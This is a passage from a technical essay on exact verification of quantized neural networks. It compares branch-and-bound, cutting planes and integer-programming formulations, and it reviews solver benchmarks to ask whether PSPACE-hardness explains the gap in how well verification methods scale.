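The number of cases can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even at a fixed bit width. Take ten copies of g, each with its own 8-bit input, and add up their outputs. The sum is always 10, but every copy whose input still has three or more possible values raises the upper bound by 1. To prove that the sum is at most 10, the verifier has to narrow all ten inputs to two values in every case. That takes 128^10 cases, or about 10^21.

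### One inequality replaces all the splits

The property has a short proof. For every integer x,

⌊x / 2⌋ ≥ (x − 1) / 2 and ⌊(x + 1) / 2⌋ ≥ x / 2.

Adding these inequalities gives

⌊x / 2⌋ + ⌊(x + 1) / 2⌋ ≥ x − ½.

The left side and x are both integers, so the left side must be at least x. Substituting this into g gives g(x) ≤ 2x + 1 − 2x = 1. The proof needs no splits and works for any bit-width. For the sum of ten copies, ten such inequalities are enough.

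The improved inequality is a cutting plane, or cut, which means that every integer solution satisfies it but some fractional solutions don't. At x = 5, it requires the two rounded values to add up to at least 5, which rules out the pair 2 and 2.5. It is also a Chvátal–Gomory cut. We get such a cut by combining known inequalities so that every variable has an integer coefficient, and then rounding the constant.

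No relaxation of a single neuron can provide this inequality, because it describes how the two rounding errors depend on each other. A verifier could also find the proof by splitting on a combination of variables. Let t be the sum of the two rounded values minus x. The cases t ≤ −1 and t ≥ 0 cover all integers. The first is impossible because t ≥ −½, and the second gives g(x) ≤ 1. The 128 cases arise only because ordinary branch-and-bound splits on one variable at a time.

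### Jeroslow's integer programs as a single neuron

Robert Jeroslow described integer programs with the same weakness in 1974, in a paper called "Trivial integer programs unsolvable by branch-and-bound". In the version that Basu (2021) gives in *Complexity of optimizing over the integers*, the task is to choose n numbers, each 0 or 1, with the largest possible sum, subject to

x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ n / 2.

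When n is odd, the answer is obviously (n − 1) / 2, but branch-and-bound needs at least 2^⌊n/2⌋ steps to prove this if it splits on one variable at a time. A single Chvátal–Gomory cut, which rounds the right side of an inequality down to a whole number, is enough to prove it.

We can turn this into a verification problem for one neuron with n inputs, each 0 or 1, where n is odd. Every weight is 2, and there is no bias or bit-shift. The problem is to decide whether the neuron can output exactly n. It can't, because its output is always even. But a relaxation that allows fractional inputs can set them all to ½, which gives n.

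Branch-and-bound fixes one input after another. It can close a case only when more than half of all the inputs are 1, which makes the output too large, or more than half are 0, which makes n unreachable. This is like a best-of-n series, which continues until one side has won a majority of the games. The number of cases is the number of ways such a series can go:

| Inputs | Cases |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
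| 21 | 705,432 |
| 101 | about 4 × 10^29 |

Even with 101 inputs, the neuron's output fits into 8 bits. Dividing the equation 2x₁ + … + 2xₙ = n by 2 shows that it has no integer solution for odd n, since the left side becomes an integer and the right side does not.

An exponentially large search tree is therefore not evidence that a problem is hard, since the method may just be unsuitable. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm, including any combination of splits and cuts, can decide all instances in polynomial time unless P = NP.

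### Cuts have bad cases too

Basu also gives an example in which branching takes far fewer steps than cuts. The problem is to find the highest point with integer coordinates in a thin triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, h). The only such points are the two lower corners, so the maximum height is 0. Splitting once on the first coordinate (at most 0 or at least 1) leaves only those corners. A proof that uses Chvátal–Gomory cuts alone needs a number of cuts at least proportional to h, which is exponential in the number of digits of h.

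Some families of problems take polynomial time with cuts and single-variable splits together, but exponential time with either technique alone. This fits experience with integer programming solvers. According to Basu, most of them stop making progress even on small problems without pruning and cuts, and they are also much slower with cuts alone.

Some problems stay hard even with more flexible splits. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) reports that a solver that can split on any linear inequality still needs at least 2^n / n cases to prove that a certain n-dimensional shape contains no integer points. Describing this shape takes exponentially many inequalities, so the instance itself is large. But the paper also shows how to derive exponential lower bounds for such splits from known lower bounds for Chvátal–Gomory proofs.

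Basu, however, describes a general algorithm, based on work by Lenstra, that handles large bit-widths well. It slices the set of solutions in well-chosen directions, and its running time is exponential only in the number of integer variables. A quantized network needs one such variable per input and a few per neuron, so verifying a linear specification takes polynomial time in the bit-width if the size of the network is fixed. This avoids the doubling with every added bit for the network g. But the running time grows roughly like 2^(n log n), where n is the number of integer variables, so the guarantee is useless in practice for a network with hundreds of neurons.

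### Tighter descriptions of one neuron help only a little

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first exact translation of multi-bit quantized networks into integer linear programs. It uses at most four constraints per neuron, plus 0-or-1 variables that select the piece of the rounded and clamped function. Interval analysis removes some of these variables before the solver starts. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the idea to PyTorch's rounding scheme and avoids the piecewise constraints, which it describes as a source of redundant variables.

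That second translation uses a large constant, usually called M, to switch between cases. These "big-M" constraints are loose when variables can take fractional values, like the earlier constraints for a binarized neuron with three inputs, and they get looser with more inputs. If a neuron needs 51 of its 101 inputs to be 1 in order to output 1, and only 50 are, it outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 50/51.

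In *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) replaced big-M constraints with the tightest possible linear description of a single quantized neuron. That description can require exponentially many inequalities, so they generate only those that the current fractional solution violates. For a neuron with n inputs, finding a violated inequality takes little more than n log n steps plus one for each flat piece of the activation function.

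They tested networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and activations of 2 to 5 bits on 150 MNIST images, with four perturbation sizes. That makes 2,400 robustness checks. None of the three relaxations splits into cases:

| Relaxation | Images verified, out of 2,400 |
|---|---|
| Two linear bounds per neuron | 865 |
| Big-M constraints | 1,519 |
| Tightest description of each neuron | 1,554 |

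The improvement over big-M was largest at 5 bits and the largest perturbation, where the number of verified images rose from 33 to 44 out of 150. When Anh-Nguyen and Huchette added branch-and-bound to get exact answers, both formulations hit the time limit of two or three minutes in five of the six settings. In the sixth, with 2-bit activations and the smallest perturbation, the tighter formulation reduced the average number of cases from about 3,900 to 3,000 but took slightly longer.

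The gain may be so small because the relaxation treats the rounding steps separately. This causes all the remaining error in the network g, where the relaxation already describes each step as tightly as possible.

### Inequalities that connect neurons

Zhou and colleagues generate cuts for idealized networks from cases that the verifier has already closed. Suppose it has proved the property for all inputs on which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then activate at least one of them, so

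z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1,

where each z is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. This cut can tighten the bounds in other parts of the search, even before the verifier has split on either ReLU. Zhou and colleagues also try to drop ReLUs that the proof didn't need, which makes the cut stronger. Earlier work had taken cuts from a general integer programming solver, but for large networks the solver often ran out of time before it found any.

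Cuts on signs can't help with g, because every sign in g is already known. A quantized network also needs cuts that relate rounded values. In a binarized network, each hidden neuron's output is a single bit, so a cut on these bits constrains the rounding itself.

Suppose neuron A outputs 1 if at least two of three inputs are 1, and neuron B outputs 1 if at least two of them are 0. They can't both output 1. But if all three inputs are ½, even the tightest relaxation of each neuron allows an output of ¾, for a total of 1.5. Since both outputs are integers, we can round the bound z_A + z_B ≤ 1.5 down to 1, just as we rounded the inequality for g.

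Kim and Luedtke look for such relations one layer at a time. They first check whether a neuron's sum can cross its threshold, given what they know about the previous layer. If it can't, they fix the neuron's output. They then take pairs of the remaining neurons and maximize one neuron's sum while requiring the other to output 1. If the maximum is below the first neuron's threshold, the two neurons can't both output 1. They test the other combinations of outputs in the same way. Each test is a small integer program without big-M constraints, and its result helps with the tests for the next layer.

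The experiments compared four versions of the integer program on nine binarized MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and limited each problem to one hour. Times and numbers of cases are geometric means, so a few extreme values have little influence.

| Inequalities added | Solved, out of 445 | Cases explored | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 376 | 9,228 | 212 |
| Tightest description of each neuron | 370 | 9,501 | 259 |
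| Fixed outputs | 388 | 78 | 41 |
| Fixed outputs and pairs | 431 | 7.3 | 26 |

Kim and Luedtke chose the perturbation sizes by searching for the limit of what each method could verify, so these are not typical success rates. The pairs helped most in deeper networks. On the largest network, with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, the average perturbation they could certify rose from 2.17 to 3.88. These figures are the total change in brightness over all pixels, where 1 is the difference between black and white.

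The four versions describe the same networks and properties and use the same solver, so a weak formulation caused most of the original search. Even with the best version, 14 of the 445 problems remained unsolved after an hour.

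## What solvers achieve, and how much of it the theory explains

Exact verifiers can prove or disprove many properties of trained quantized networks, but only for networks much smaller than those that verifiers of idealized networks can handle. Henzinger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that their PSPACE-hardness theorem partly explains this gap in size.

### The 2021 baseline

Henzinger and colleagues translate the network into a bit-vector formula, simplify it with interval analysis and give it to the solver Boolector. They tested this on 6-bit classifiers for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They describe a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 10 outputs, which makes 52,650 parameters. Each property requires the classification to stay the same if every pixel changes by at most r steps, where r is the attack radius. The table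 compares their method with the earlier encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues, run with the better of two SAT solvers.

| Radius | MNIST, earlier encoding | MNIST, 2021 method | Fashion-MNIST, earlier encoding | Fashion-MNIST, 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
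| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 (55.7%) | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

The median time for a solved MNIST property fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The time limit must have been more than five hours, because the earlier encoding with the slower SAT solver took 18,789 seconds on average for the properties it solved.

The run times confirm that simplifying the clamps mattered far more than shortening the bit-vectors. With all techniques switched on, the solver spent 7.9 hours on the MNIST properties it decided. Without simplified clamps, it decided far fewer and spent 83.2 hours on them. Without shorter bit-vectors, it decided almost as many as with all techniques, in only 5.1 hours. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that shortening creates extra dependencies between variables, which hamper the quick local search that Boolector tries before bit-blasting.

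### The same networks as integer programs

Zhang and colleagues reran the 2021 tool on the same images and compared it with QVIP, their verifier based on integer programming. All networks in this test were quantized to 6 bits, and each property had a two-hour limit. The table gives the share of properties solved on MNIST.

| Hidden layers | Method | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
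| 64 | Bit-vector formula | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| 64 | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | Bit-vector formula | 83.7% | 22.0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| 100 | QVIP | 100% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 87.9% |
| 64 and 32 | Bit-vector formula | 42.0% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 and 32 | QVIP | 100% | 95.9% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

QVIP used 28 threads here and the bit-vector tool used one, but the extra threads explain little of the difference. On one thread, QVIP still solved 20.4% in the hardest setting. For the 53 properties that both tools solved on the smallest network at radius 4, the bit-vector tool took 4,800 seconds in total and single-threaded QVIP took 11 seconds.

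The size of the 2021 network in the first row is also in doubt. Zhang and colleagues downloaded that network and list it with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons. Their success rates are within about one percentage point of the published ones, so they almost certainly tested the same network. When they trained their own network with both hidden layers, the 2021 tool solved nothing on it at radius 3 or 4. The baseline results therefore probably come from the smaller network. The second hidden layer adds only about 3% to the number of parameters, but it also adds another rounding and clamping step.

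### Larger networks at 8 bits

EQV, the tool from *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, combines an integer program with bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. It handles MNIST networks in PyTorch's standard 8-bit format. The next table shows how many of 100 images it left undecided after 30 minutes per image.

| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
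|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 3 | 16 | 37 | 34 |
| Two hidden layers of 256 | 8 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| Two hidden layers of 512 | 11 | 82 | 92 | 78 |
| One convolutional layer with four channels | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The largest network has about 670,000 parameters. At radius 4, EQV proved it robust on 88 images and found a counterexample for one. Large radii can be easier than medium ones because counterexamples become easy to find. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern, with the hardest cases close to the largest radius at which the network is still robust.

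The percentages of properties solved in different papers are hard to compare, even for networks of the same size. Zhang and colleagues' tool, QVIP, solved every property at radius 10 on their own 8-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, taking 0.8 seconds on average. But in the comparison with EQV, QVIP timed out after five minutes on all 100 images at radius 8, on a network with the same layers but different weights.

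For 1-bit networks, Kim and Luedtke's integer programs solved almost all test problems within an hour each. Other recent work uses Ising solvers, which look for the lowest-energy state of many interacting two-valued variables. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies them to robustness. Vadlamani, Singh, Kong and colleagues propose specialized hardware for the 1-bit case in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026). For quantized networks in general, Debbas and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that exact methods still require a lot of computation and "struggle to scale".

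### What verifiers of idealized networks can do

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, for which the time limit was 100 seconds per problem. The networks also include one with 138 million parameters.

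Network size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, since some properties of the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. Many of the problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that attacks the network and then propagates linear bounds without splitting into cases, solved 1,551 problems (46% of the total).

Idealized networks can still be hard to verify. The competition includes problems from six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. In preliminary tests on 60,000 properties of these networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each. On the worst network, it left 14.3% undecided.

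The competition also requires a weaker guarantee than bit-precise verification. Many of the tools analyze networks in real arithmetic, while the organizers check counterexamples by running the network in floating point. A counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 earns full points, although it cannot refute another tool's proof.

Even with these reservations, the gap is clear. EQV already fails on most MNIST images at radius 8 on a network with 670,000 parameters, and MNIST is an easier dataset than those used for the competition's larger image classifiers.

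### Does PSPACE-hardness explain the gap?

In their introduction, Henzinger and colleagues say that their theorem gives first evidence that quantized networks are harder to verify, "thus explaining the scalability-gap". Later they write, more cautiously, that it "sheds some light" on the gap and shows that the gap is "not solely due to practical inefficiency of existing methods". They suggest studying other specification languages next.

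The theorem does not apply to any of the benchmarks above, because the networks are quantized to at most 10 bits and the properties only compare output scores. Finding a counterexample in such cases is in NP by the results of Alsmann and colleagues, as it is for idealized networks. QVIP solved the 2021 instances hundreds of times faster without changing the problem or its complexity class, which means the earlier method caused much of the slowness.

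Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the 2021 tool is slow because its formulas write widths in binary and contain many if-then-else operations. The if-then-else explanation fits the ablation, in which simplifying the clamps helped so much. The binary widths are unlikely to matter at 6 bits, where writing the width in unary would add only a few symbols.

Two problems can both be NP-complete and still differ greatly in difficulty in practice. With hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, trying every activation pattern of the idealized network takes at most 2^96 linear programs, or about 10^29. Trying every input of the quantized network at radius 1 can take 3^784 runs, or about 10^374. No solver works this way, but the comparison shows that a quantized network can be much harder to verify than an idealized one.

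### Relaxations, arithmetic and effort

Weak relaxations are the best-supported explanation. On an 8-bit network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, EQV's integer program alone timed out on 95 of 100 images at radius 4, under a five-minute limit. Adding bound propagation reduced this to 8, and adding the search for counterexamples reduced it to 5. At radius 8, where the bounds are looser, the same three versions timed out on 100, 78 and 72 images. The exact solver seems to finish mainly when the bounds leave it little to search. Idealized verifiers also depend on good bounds, but rounding makes them harder to get. For 1-bit networks, the success of Kim and Luedtke's extra inequalities shows how much a loose formulation can hinder a solver.

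SAT solvers have difficulty with multiplication and long sums, which accounts for part of the 2021 results. Giacobbe and colleagues had already found that reordering the sums made larger formulas solvable without changing what the network computes. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), negative numbers in the formula for a quantized network caused a "significant slowdown" in the solver Bitwuzla. Rewriting each weighted sum in an equivalent form, with only non-negative numbers in the multiplications and a single subtraction at the end, made the check faster.

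However, this explanation does not cover QVIP or EQV, which time out even though they never build a multiplication circuit. It also does not fit 1-bit networks, which need no multiplication. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* cites Jia and Rinard for the observation that verifying these networks has scaled even worse than verifying real-valued ones.

Much more engineering effort has gone into α,β-CROWN than into QVIP and EQV. α,β-CROWN builds on seven earlier methods and runs on graphics processors, whereas QVIP and EQV pass their integer programs to a general-purpose solver on ordinary processors. Competitions also focus mostly on idealized networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight participating teams, and the field has grown since. Only one of the benchmarks that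 Ladner and colleagues describe uses quantized networks. These are 1-bit traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and the benchmark has 45 problems, each with a 480-second limit.

More hardware alone is unlikely to close the gap. Running EQV's integer program and bound propagation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%. Better software might do more, and it now takes much less effort to write. Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. A similar effort for 8-bit networks would show how much of the gap comes from a lack of development work. But the methods that work so well on graphics processors are themselves relaxations with branch-and-bound, so rounding may limit what they can achieve.

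### Run time against width

If the number of bits makes these problems hard, run time should rise with the width when everything else stays the same. Henzinger and colleagues cite a finding by Giacobbe and colleagues that dropping the lowest bit of every variable halves the run time on average. But dropping the bit also changes what the network computes, and even without that change, the shorter run time would not be evidence for PSPACE-hardness. Ordinary branch-and-bound also needs twice as many cases for each extra bit on the rounding network whose output is always 1, although the property being checked is linear.

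In the 2021 ablation, which does keep the function fixed, shorter bit-vectors saved no time overall. But the ablation removes only bits that the interval analysis has shown to be unnecessary, so it tests the effect of the formula's length, not the network's precision.

Zhang and colleagues varied the precision itself. They kept the layers the same and trained a separate network for each width. At radius 6, with a limit of two hours, QVIP achieved the following (times are averages over solved properties):

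| Width in bits | Solved, one hidden layer of 100 | Time | Solved, hidden layers of 64 and 32 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 379 s | 26% | 1,406 s |
| 6 | 61.0% | 283 s | 4% | 3,658 s |
| 8 | 100% | 0.5 s | 100% | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 100% | 0.6 s | 100% | 1.1 s |

The networks with more bits were far easier to verify, the opposite of what one would expect if extra bits caused the difficulty. They were also more robust, though, so a radius of 6 was probably well within their limits. At radius 30, QVIP solved every property of the 4-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, but only 62.1% for its 8-bit counterpart. At these bit widths, difficulty seems to depend more on how close the radius is to the network's limit of robustness than on the number of bits.

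A cleaner experiment would round one trained network to several bit widths and choose the radius at each width so that the properties are equally close to that limit.

Verifying the same network with and without rounding, using the same solver, would isolate the effect of rounding. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* comes close by comparing four networks with their quantized versions. More properties stayed undecided for the quantized versions, and the paper concludes that they "might be" harder to verify. But the verification methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding. Removing only the rounding constraints from EQV's integer program would isolate it.

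One could also vary the relaxation while keeping the function fixed. The VNN-COMP benchmark Relusplitter does this for idealized networks. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more ReLUs can be either active or inactive, which makes the same property harder to prove. A version for rounding steps would show how much loose relaxations increase solving time at a given width.

Testing the PSPACE explanation requires verifying the same networks at growing widths with two kinds of specification, one that compares outputs and one that uses bitwise conditions taken from quantified formulas. None of the experiments above does this. The widths would have to go well beyond those of real hardware, because a 64-bit value has room for only six "for all" variables.
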